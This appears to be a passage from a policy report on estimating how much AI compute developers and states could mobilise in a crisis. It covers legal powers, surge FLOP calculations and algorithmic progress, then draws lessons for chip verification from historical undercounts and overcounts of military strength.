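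Over a year or more, ordinary growth adds more compute than any emergency measure. Epoch AI expected both OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, partly because outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. A year of normal purchases would add more than 5 million H100e to OpenAI's stock, bringing it to about 7 million. Moving chips from its customers to research at the end of 2025 would have released 0.7 million. An estimate based on year-old figures can therefore be wrong by much more than any error in the release share would cause.

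### What governments can order

A government would have to mobilise mostly private chips, much as the United States relied on private factories after 1941. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the US government would have few firms to approach.

The US government's main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 101 lets the President require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before any other. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. These terms are broad enough that a priority order for cloud computing would probably be lawful. But he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the need can't otherwise be met without serious disruption.

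The act also removes much of the contractual obstacle to recalling leased chips, because it protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract. If the President gave SpaceX a priority order for Colossus, Anthropic probably could not sue for its lost capacity. Under the Commerce Department's ordinary rules, a company would still have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the order's priority rating.

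The President can't use the act to seize a data centre. The original version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Most of the rest of the act is also temporary, so an analyst should check that Congress has renewed it.

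China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the government to requisition civilian property, but only after a formal decision. The Standing Committee of the national legislature can order mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. If state reserves then fall short, the authorities can take over civilian facilities, equipment and sites. Organisations must comply, and the owners are entitled to compensation. The law covers property that an organisation uses as well as property it owns, so it should apply to a leased data centre in China. It gives the government no practical control over chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, because the chips' owners or the American government could cut off access.

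China is also preparing to share compute in peacetime. Under a 2025 plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology aims to connect the country's public computing centres under common standards by 2028, so that users can find and use capacity elsewhere. The resulting network would be closer to a marketplace than a command system, but in a crisis officials could use it, together with the national survey of computing facilities, to find idle chips.

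Neither government appears to have used these laws to order a company to devote AI chips to a particular task. The clearest use of the Defense Production Act on AI compute was the reporting requirement in President Biden's October 2023 order, which has since been revoked. The requirement gave the government information but no control over the chips. An estimate that depends on either state's powers should therefore allow for delay, lawsuits and engineers who have never carried out such an order.

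ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American laboratory does, and that competition between them makes this difficult. Beijing could use its legal control to order rivals to pool their chips. Linking scattered clusters of Huawei and Nvidia chips into one machine would be harder, so pooling would help more with inference and small experiments than with one very large training run.

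### What a surge could compute

A round million H100e running for 90 days at 30% utilisation would perform

$$10^6 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.30 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 4.6 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

The calculation assumes that all the chips are available from the first day, run at 8-bit precision and achieve 30% of their rated speed. Dean assumes 40%, but the lower rate allows for a mixed fleet assembled in a hurry. At 16-bit precision, the total would be 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If the developer instead kept to 8-bit precision but spent the first 30 days moving data and software, it would be 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Under the original assumptions, OpenAI's 1.57 million H100e would reach 7.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

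Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, from SpaceX's laboratory, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The million chips could do that much work in ten days. Developers now rarely disclose their training compute, so larger runs have probably taken place since. All the jobs in the fleet would share the 4.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If only 300,000 H100e had links fast enough for a single run, that run would reach 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

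### How much better algorithms add

The same chips achieve more each year because researchers find better ways to train models. Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

- **About 3x a year.** Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.
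- **About 6x a year, with a wide range.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models on a common scale built from many benchmarks and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given position on it was falling. This is closer to what people mean by a capable model, but the data are sparser.
- **16x to 60x a year for catching up.** Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls once a leader has got there. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, which makes their task much easier.

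The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference after two years. The last column of the table shows how many H100e a developer would then need to match today's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run within 90 days, again at 30% utilisation. With no algorithmic progress, it would need about 108,000.

| Yearly gain | Gain after two years | Effective compute of the 90-day surge | H100e needed to match the run |
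|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x | 4.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 12,000 |
| 6x | 36x | 1.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 3,000 |
| 16x | 256x | 1.2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 420 |
| 60x | 3,600x | 1.7 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 30 |

The effective-compute figures in the last two rows are mainly a warning against applying catch-up rates to a leading developer. Such a developer has nobody to copy, so using these rates for its surge would overstate the result by a factor of 28 to 400 relative to the estimate at 3x a year. The catch-up rates do apply to a small actor trying to reproduce an existing model. At 16x a year, that actor could match the run after two years with a cluster no larger than many ordinary server rooms, which is far too small for satellites to find reliably. Even the 3x estimate is uncertain, because the interval for its doubling time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a two-year gain of anywhere from 3x to 28x.

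Improvements in algorithms matter much less in a short crisis. Over 90 days, a gain of 3x a year adds about 30%, and 6x a year adds about 55%. If two rivals improve at the same rate, their relative strength doesn't change. A surge can also slow improvement, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a developer that puts every chip into one training run has to stop experimenting.

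## Historical cases in which real strength exceeded the declared or counted figure

No developer or state has yet mobilised its chips in an emergency, so analysts cannot check estimates of mobilisable compute against real events, as they can for armies, fleets and weapons programmes. In five twentieth-century cases, a war or an inspection revealed strength that a state had not declared or that its rivals had not counted. The true figure was about 20% higher than the declared or counted one in the mildest case and possibly ninety times as high in the worst.

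These cases are well known because the estimates failed, so they show how people undercount but not how often. Countries have also overcounted their rivals' weapons, as the United States did with Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s and with Iraq's weapons in 2003.

### German reserves in 1914

Before the First World War, the large European armies had active formations, in which conscripts served under professional officers, and reserve formations, which the state filled with former conscripts when it mobilised. French officers understood this system well because France used it too. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopaedia, France copied German conscription in the 1870s, along with the German staff system, the only one that could handle so many active and reserve troops.

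French generals misjudged how Germany would use its reserves. They thought reserve formations had too few officers and too little training to attack, and many assumed that Germany would keep its own for garrisons and sieges. Germany instead put whole reserve corps into the armies that marched through Belgium.

According to the British historian Basil Liddell Hart, French planners allowed for up to 68 German infantry divisions in the west. Germany deployed the equivalent of 83½, or 1.23 times as many, counting its second-line troops. The error was larger in August 1914, when French intelligence counted only active divisions as the armies moved up and so missed about half of the German force.

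The undercount also misled the French about the German plan, because without its reserves the German army would have been too small to sweep widely through Belgium while holding Lorraine. History Hit's *3 Reasons For French Weakness at the Battle of the Frontiers* notes that French intelligence underestimated both the German army in Belgium and the forces facing the French Third and Fourth Armies. The French discovered the Germans' actual strength when they attacked, and suffered heavy losses.

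On 24 August, after the defeat, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, still told the war minister that his troops had failed despite the superior numbers he had secured for them. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914, l'offensive à outrance, mythe ou réalité* says they were outnumbered. Joffre was defending himself, so it is hard to know whether he believed this.

Before the First World War, French intelligence obtained German mobilisation papers which suggested that Germany would use reserves at the front, but the French high command gave the papers too little weight.

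### Soviet divisions in 1941

The German army made a larger error of the same kind before it invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. The U.S. Army's *German Campaign in Russia* gives the final German estimate of the Red Army as 170 rifle divisions, about 33 cavalry divisions and 46 motorised or armoured brigades. On 11 August General Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary, "we reckoned with about 200 enemy divisions. Now we have already counted 360." The new count was 1.8 times the figure he had expected, even after seven weeks of heavy Soviet losses.

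Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, compares the diary with later research on the Red Army. It had 401 divisions on 1 August, after forming 144 new ones and losing 46. It must therefore have had about 303 when the invasion began, which allows a rough breakdown of the German error:

| | Divisions |
|---|---|
| German estimate before the invasion | about 200 |
| Already existing but uncounted | about 103 |
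| Formed between 22 June and 1 August | +144 |
| Lost in the same period | −46 |
| Red Army on 1 August | 401 |

The 103 divisions the Germans failed to count correspond to hidden computing power. They missed them mainly because their intelligence did not reach far enough into the Soviet Union. Radio intercepts were their only reliable source before the invasion, and the listening stations covered only the western part of the country. Soviet protests also limited reconnaissance flights.

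The sources disagree about how well the Germans counted the troops near the border. Megargee writes that they overestimated the number of units in the western military districts by 30–50%. But the U.S. Army study lists a German estimate of 138 divisions and 40 brigades there, while most Soviet accounts give 170 divisions, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of another U.S. Army history. The larger error was clearly about the interior. The Germans believed the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had over 5 million. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, puts about 2.7 million of them in the theatre of war, so the German figure was much closer to the number of troops there.

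The Soviet Union had not yet formed the other 144 divisions, so no count of existing units could have included them. In peacetime its military districts trained conscripts and maintained cadres, the small permanent staffs around which a unit could grow. On mobilisation the districts called up former conscripts to fill the units. By 1 July they had called up 5.3 million men. German intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the reserves to replace the armies near the border.

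On 3 July 1941 Halder wrote that the campaign against the Soviet Union was probably already won. Five days later he and the army's commander-in-chief told Hitler that they had identified 164 Soviet rifle divisions. They counted 89 as destroyed, 46 as still able to fight, 18 as in secondary theatres and 11 as unaccounted for. Their count did not allow for new divisions.

The Germans estimated the Soviet air force at 8,000 aircraft, yet Soviet factories had built 17,745 military aircraft since January 1939 alone. Some of these would have crashed or worn out, but probably not most of them. The Germans could have learned from factory evidence that their estimate was too low. In the spring of 1941, German air force experts visited six aircraft plants in the Urals and reported a large production programme, but their superiors ignored the report.

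By Glantz's count, which treats a brigade as half a division, the Red Army had raised 821 division equivalents and lost 229 by the end of 1941. It had lost at least 4.4 million men, nearly its entire strength in June, but still had 5.3 million in the summer of 1942. Even an accurate count in June 1941 would soon have been a poor guide to Soviet strength.

The number of divisions is a crude measure of strength, however. None of the 170 divisions in the western districts was at full strength when the war began, and Halder thought the new ones were poorly armed and led. Soviet fighting power therefore exceeded the German estimate by less than the number of divisions did. Halder edited his diary heavily after the war, so it needs some care as a source, but his count of 360 is plausible because it is somewhat below the 447 divisions that the Red Army had fielded by 1 August, including those it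 had lost.

### Warship tonnage between the wars

Germany and Japan falsified the figures that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s required them to declare, whereas in 1914 and 1941 the stronger side had not declared a number. The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and cruisers to 10,000. These limits applied to standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew and ammunition but without fuel. The London Treaty of 1930 also capped each navy's total cruiser tonnage. A separate agreement in 1935 allowed Germany to build up to 35% of British tonnage.

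Germany told Britain in July 1936 that its new battleship, later named Bismarck, would displace 35,000 tons. NavWeaps' *The Ship* gives the true standard displacement as 41,673 tons, 1.19 times the declared figure. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare gives the intended standard displacement as 45,000 tons, but this is probably the design displacement, which includes some fuel.

Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons each, but the first displaced about 11,200 tons when completed in 1935, 1.3 times the declared figure. The understatement was especially useful under a cap on total tonnage. If all four ships of the class were equally overweight, Japan had about 10,800 undeclared tons, more than the declared tonnage of another cruiser. Japan also designed the ships so that it could later replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, and did so after the treaties lapsed.

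Germany declared the Bismarck's beam accurately, at 118 feet, but gave its draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, as only 26 feet. The ship actually drew 28.5 feet at standard displacement and 30.5 feet at design displacement, when it weighed 3,529 tons more. Each foot of draught therefore supported about 1,800 tons, and a hull of the same length and beam would have displaced about 37,100 tons at 26 feet. The false draught concealed about two-thirds of the undeclared weight. An outsider who accepted it would have calculated a displacement only about 6% above the declared figure, too small a discrepancy to prove anything.

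Britain's Director of Naval Construction noticed that the ship was unusually broad and shallow, and concluded that Germany meant to use it in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. Some senior naval officers agreed, and this welcome explanation made it easier to accept the declared tonnage.

False declarations of this kind could not last indefinitely. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had led the German navy, agreed at his Nuremberg trial that any expert who saw two earlier ships at sea would have realised they were far heavier than the planned 10,000 tons. A false figure was most useful while a ship was under construction and rivals were deciding what to build in response. In November 1937, United Press Association's *German Navy* reported that Germany's naval yearbook still listed two battleships at 35,000 tons, and added that the programme kept to the agreed ratio.

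The other parties also had little reason to act on their suspicions. The treaties gave them no right to board and measure a ship, so they could not have proved a violation. An accusation could have ended an agreement that Britain valued because it limited the size of the German fleet. Japan's departure from the treaty system also allowed the remaining parties to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, which put the Bismarck's true displacement below the limit before Germany had finished the ship.

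The British public heard of the deception only after the Royal Navy sank the Bismarck in May 1941. The Daily Express (1941) reported suggestions that the ship had been much heavier than declared, and wrote that, if they were true, Germany had been deceiving Britain since 1937. The suggestions came from a British officer who thought it looked like a ship of about 50,000 tons. His estimate was close to its weight with full fuel tanks, 49,136 tons. But the declared 35,000 tons excluded fuel, so comparing the two figures would have made the understatement look more than twice as large as it was.

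### Iraq's undeclared programmes

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors checked this material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working to enrich uranium for a bomb in buildings it had not declared, some of them on the same site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

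Intelligence agencies also missed most of the programme. According to a US Air Force study of the war, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than 20. Both figures, however, count a small workshop the same as an enrichment plant.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider access. Iraq's first nuclear declarations, in April 1991, covered little that the IAEA did not already know. Then an Iraqi engineer who had defected told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons to make its first atomic bombs, but few analysts expected any state to return to a method that was so old and needed so much electricity.

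In June inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design in Baghdad. They refused to hand the documents back, and Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days. The defector had told inspectors what to look for, but the inspectors' photographs and the documents they found made it much harder for Iraq to deny the programme.

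Iraq had hidden the power supply to its calutron plant at Tarmiya. David Kay, who led several of the inspections, later said that the electricity came through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. From above, the plant did not appear to have enough power for enrichment.

UN inspectors played a larger part in exposing Iraq's biological weapons programme, which Iraq had denied. They compared Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, with its known uses. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 and could not account for about 17 tonnes. It said the medium was for hospitals, but hospitals buy small packages for diagnostic tests, and much of this had arrived in large drums. Faced with this discrepancy, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for use as weapons, but denied having filled any weapons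 with them.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to reveal what he knew, so it made new disclosures. It admitted filling 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found over half a million pages of documents. It also admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash programme to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. The inspectors had counted this uranium correctly, but Iraq had planned to use it in a bomb before they could respond.

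After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA obtained stronger powers through agreements called Additional Protocols. States that accept one must declare more kinds of sites, and inspectors can visit suspicious places with much less political difficulty. Baker finds that the inspection system based on these protocols has had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but the detection rate may still be below 100%, because undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

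### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its processing plant and took samples of plutonium and waste, and laboratories determined when the plutonium had been separated.

The method relies on radioactive decay. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of the two is approximately

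$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = 2^{t/14.3} - 1$$

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every sample taken in 1992 should have had a ratio of roughly 10%. Instead, the samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match that in the declared plutonium, so some of the plutonium separated from that waste was missing.

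The samples proved that the declaration was false but did not show how much plutonium it left out. To find out, inspectors needed to examine two sites that seemed to contain waste from undeclared separations. American satellite photographs showed that North Korea had tried to disguise one of them. The IAEA formally demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

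American intelligence agencies later judged that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg, nearly ninety times the 90 grams North Korea had declared. This ratio is by far the least certain of the five cases, because it depends on an estimate of how much fuel North Korea had taken out of its reactor.

### How far the cases carry over to chips

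In these cases, real strength exceeded the declared or counted figure because of uncounted reserves, false figures or undeclared sites. AI chips are easier to count than reserve soldiers in one respect, because only a few companies make them. The Soviet Union could draw on millions of former conscripts whom foreign analysts could not see. An estimate based on those companies' sales includes chips in a country's interior as well as those near its border, provided the analyst knows where the chips went.

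New chips also cannot appear as fast as new Soviet divisions did. The Red Army formed 144 divisions in 40 days, nearly half as many as it had started with. At the recent growth rate estimated by Epoch AI, buyers worldwide would add about 14% to their starting stock of chips in an average 40 days of 2026, and any one country would get only some of those chips.

However, analysts could easily repeat the 1914 mistake. An analyst who counts only a developer's training clusters, assuming that chips serving customers are unsuitable for research, may be applying one developer's practice to another. Older and poorly connected chips resemble reserve divisions, and the analyst should count them separately and discount them for their weaknesses.

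Understatements as large as those common in the naval cases would be hard to detect from outside a data centre, because even the Mogami's factor of 1.3 is within the usual margin of error of Epoch AI's power estimates. Inspectors with access could count the chips and test the speed of a sample, which is simpler than weighing a battleship. The refitted Japanese cruisers are still a relevant warning, because an operator could replace the chips with better ones soon after the inspectors left.

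Undeclared sites are the most worrying case because chips are much easier to move than calutrons. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 H100s and their servers weigh around 160 tonnes, or about eight lorry loads. However, moving a cluster interrupts its work, and the new site still needs power and cooling. Buried cables like those at Tarmiya could hide part of the power supply.

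Chips also lack the physical record that exposed North Korea. Plutonium contains evidence of when it was separated, and Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. A chip's serial number shows where the chip came from but not what it has computed. Baker proposes building monitoring into the chips instead, and concludes that this could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear verification was. This depends on developing secure methods that states would accept, and on inspections to check the chips for tampering. Built-in monitoring would also do little about the millions of chips already sold without it.

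Inspectors in Iraq could tell that 17 tonnes of growth medium were unaccounted for without finding a laboratory. Their method is probably the most transferable to chips, where the equivalent would be to match manufacturers' serial numbers with the chips present at declared sites.

| Mechanism | Cases (true figure ÷ earlier figure) | Method that would have caught it | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
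| Uncounted reserves | Germany 1914 (1.2); Soviet Union 1941 (1.8) | Count trained reservists, cadres and factory output as well as active units | Count all chips sold, including those that serve customers, are rented out or are idle |
| False figures | Bismarck (1.2); Mogami class (1.3) | Board the ship and measure its draught and load | Count chips on site and test the speed of a sample |
| Undeclared sites | Iraq 1991 (over 10, in sites); North Korea 1992 (perhaps 90, in plutonium) | Compare imports with known uses, analyse samples, interview defectors and inspect suspicious sites | Match serial numbers from sales with declared chips, then follow up gaps using power data, informants and inspections |

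## Historical cases in which real strength fell short of the claimed or feared figure

American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s, Soviet missiles a few years later and Iraqi weapons in 2002. They had few direct observations and relied heavily on assumptions about what each country could make or wanted to have. In early 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have at least 35 times as many long-range missile launchers by mid-1961 as it actually had.

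### The bomber gap

In 1954 American observers in Moscow first saw a new long-range Soviet jet bomber, which they called the Bison. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how US Air Force analysts turned such sightings into a forecast. At an air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it could put in the air at once.

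The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* gives a different version, in which the same ten aircraft circled back and passed the stand again in new formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts doubled this to 40. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the count that analysts doubled was already twice the number of aircraft that flew.

The longer-term forecast came from the factory:

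1. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison plant in Moscow from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War, and attachés reported any extensions.
2. They calculated how many bombers the plant could build if it used the space efficiently and worked two shifts.
3. They raised this figure over time with a "learning curve", an American industry rule that output grows as a factory gains experience.
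4. They assumed that a second plant would open once the first reached its peak.

The calculation gave about 500 Soviet bombers by the early 1960s, although no step measured how many bombers the plant was building. American planners also believed the Soviet Union would need about 500 to attack its main targets in the United States. According to Kaplan, that belief made analysts too ready to accept any evidence that fitted it. The foreword to an estimate of March 1956 stated the uncertainty more openly. It described the figures as forces "which the USSR could acquire" and probably would, but without confidence that it would have them.

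CIA economists found a better method, similar to the wartime work on German tanks. In photographs of Bisons, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the plant built bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The Air Force objected that the sample was too small. But with batches of ten, about half of all tail numbers should have ended in 5 to 9. The chance that ten random sightings would include none of these is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand.

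The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (May 1957) compared the previous year's forecast with the evidence. The Bear was a propeller-driven bomber of similar range.

| Bombers in operational units | Forecast for mid-1957 | Estimate in May 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Bison | about 90 | 35–45 |
| Bear | about 130 | 30–40 |

The forecast was roughly three times too high after a year. The memorandum also questioned the forecast of about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but favoured waiting for the next annual estimate over correcting one part of the old one. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, records how the forecast was gradually lowered. The 1957 estimate was still 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, and the 1958 estimate cut this to 100 to 200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in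 all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

The U-2 spy plane made five flights over the Soviet Union in June and July 1956, and its photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the country had almost 100 Bison bombers. The official forecast of Soviet bomber numbers remained high for more than a year afterwards, so the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* gives the photographs too much credit when it says they settled the controversy. They were good evidence of how few bombers existed, but not of how many the factories would build by 1960.

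### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number.

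Soviet leaders encouraged the error. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". This false declaration overstated Soviet strength, whereas those for the Bismarck and the Mogami cruisers had understated the ships' size. CIA analysts who reviewed such statements that year accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

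By August 1958 the Soviet Union had launched only six ICBMs, which suggested that the forecast was wrong. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew that his company needed at least 20 tests before a missile was ready for service. He decided that the CIA must have missed many Soviet tests, rather than that the forecast was wrong. He persuaded Senator Stuart Symington, who took the complaint to the CIA's director and then to President Eisenhower. An official committee found no extra ICBM tests and suggested that Lanphier's sources had included shorter-range missiles.

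By 1960 the agencies disagreed openly. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list their competing 1960 forecasts, shown in the first row below. The last row gives estimates made after satellite photographs became available.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
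| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961, for 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

Later analysis put the true number of launchers in mid-1961 at four.

The lack of visible launch sites should have counted for more. In spring 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range and rated four others possible and none probable. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. A programme on that scale was unlikely to have left so few traces.

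The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing evidence of Soviet missiles. This was partly reasonable, because the U-2 had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, claimed that the missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. No search could have disproved that claim, because the officers could treat every empty site as a sign of better concealment.

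Two new sources ended the dispute. The first successful Corona photographic satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to the September 1961 estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so the leadership had probably decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. Analysts had seen it tested repeatedly and wrongly assumed that mass deployment would follow.

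The same document predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force had expected about 250. The later count was 91. The forecast was accurate, probably because analysts had begun working from sites they could see or had reason to suspect, and from how long each would take to build, instead of from factory capacity.

Khrushchev's claims had some basis. The September estimate credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. An observer who heard only that the country had hundreds of missiles could easily have assumed they could reach the United States. Similarly, a reader can overestimate training capacity from an exaflop total that includes chips unfit for training.

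Institutional interests also affected the estimates. The Air Force could justify a larger budget if the Soviet missile force was large, while the Army and Navy gained from a low estimate because they competed for the same money. Many officials dismissed the Army and Navy forecasts for that reason, but those forecasts were the closest to the truth. An agency's interest is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't show that its number is wrong.

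Even careful analysts could be misled if they received only one agency's figures. Strategists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union would attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was a generous allowance for error but didn't know that other agencies were predicting only 50.

### Iraq in 2003

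In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and was again producing chemical ones. They put its chemical stockpile at up to 500 tonnes. After the invasion, a presidential commission concluded that these judgments "were all wrong". American search teams found some chemical munitions from before 1991 but no stockpile.

Part of the error came from gaps in Iraq's accounts. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document indicated Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared using up 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The following month Blix warned against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he did not rule it out.

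Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not fully document the destruction. Inspectors would have found gaps in its records whether Iraq had kept the weapons or destroyed them, so the gaps were weak evidence for either explanation. A similar discrepancy had helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995, but in that case inspectors followed it up and obtained an admission. In 2002 analysts treated the missing quantities as a stockpile without comparable confirmation.

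Weapons that Iraq had failed to destroy would also have lost some of their value. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts had not allowed for how the chemical and biological agents left after 1991 would deteriorate, and had wrongly assumed that production would keep growing despite inspections.

Iraq's earlier lies made it harder to believe that it could be obstructing inspectors for any reason other than to hide weapons. The CIA reviewed its own mistakes in a 2006 paper, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive later obtained. The paper faulted analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship". A regime that feared its enemies and its own people might obstruct inspectors even if it had nothing left to hide. Time's less kind summary of the CIA's argument was that the agency believed Saddam Hussein was lying about his weapons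 because he had lied about them before.

Other inquiries put more of the blame on the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in July 2004 that their judgments "either overstated or were not supported by" the evidence, as the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. It also blamed groupthink for the analysts' failure to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. The presidential commission criticised the agencies for collecting information poorly, making mistakes in analysing it and, according to Salon (2005), not making clear how much of their analysis was assumption. Policymakers who read the estimate of "up to 500 tonnes" could not tell that nobody had seen a stockpile of that size.

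Institutional interest is harder to establish here than in the missile gap. Time's *No Holds Barred* notes that the commission found no political pressure on analysts to support the administration's conclusions. But the commission did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated the intelligence to justify the invasion.

### The same mistakes with chips

Estimates of compute can confuse capacity with output, as the bomber forecast did. Counting only the processors that Chinese factories could make would ignore Huawei's shortage of memory, and assuming that the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site run at their full rating would overstate the computing power inside. Cooling capacity, like floor space at the Bison plant, sets an upper limit on a building's output but is poor evidence of the actual amount.

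The GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites may or may not be in China. An analyst can include them in an upper limit on China's hidden capacity, but should not add all of them to a central estimate until someone has traced at least some of them there. The analyst should also make a deduction for old chips that have failed, because sales records still include them, much as records of Iraq's weapons still included those that had deteriorated.

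The people who supply estimates of a rival's compute often have an interest in the result. A developer that wants faster permits for power plants benefits if officials believe China is close behind. A chip company that wants to export to China benefits if officials believe Chinese chips are already good. Officials who defend export controls have the opposite interest. The Commerce Department, which runs those controls, gave an unusually low figure for Huawei's output in 2025. It may have been counting a narrower category, but the low figure also supported the case for the controls.

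### Who gains from overstating compute

Developers have commercial reasons to announce large figures. OpenAI's finance chief has argued that revenue grows with compute, so investors who accept the argument will expect more gigawatts to bring more income. Prospectuses deserve more trust than press releases because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Prestige also matters, particularly to local governments in China, some of which have built computing centres that few customers use.

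A sincere announcement can also turn out wrong. Khazna planned to have its 100 MW data centre in Ajman operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later delayed completion of the first phase by more than a year. If the 100 MW was IT power and the building held chips like those at Abilene, it would have provided about 124,000 H100e. An analyst who counted the data centre as running in autumn 2025 would have overstated Khazna's compute by that amount.

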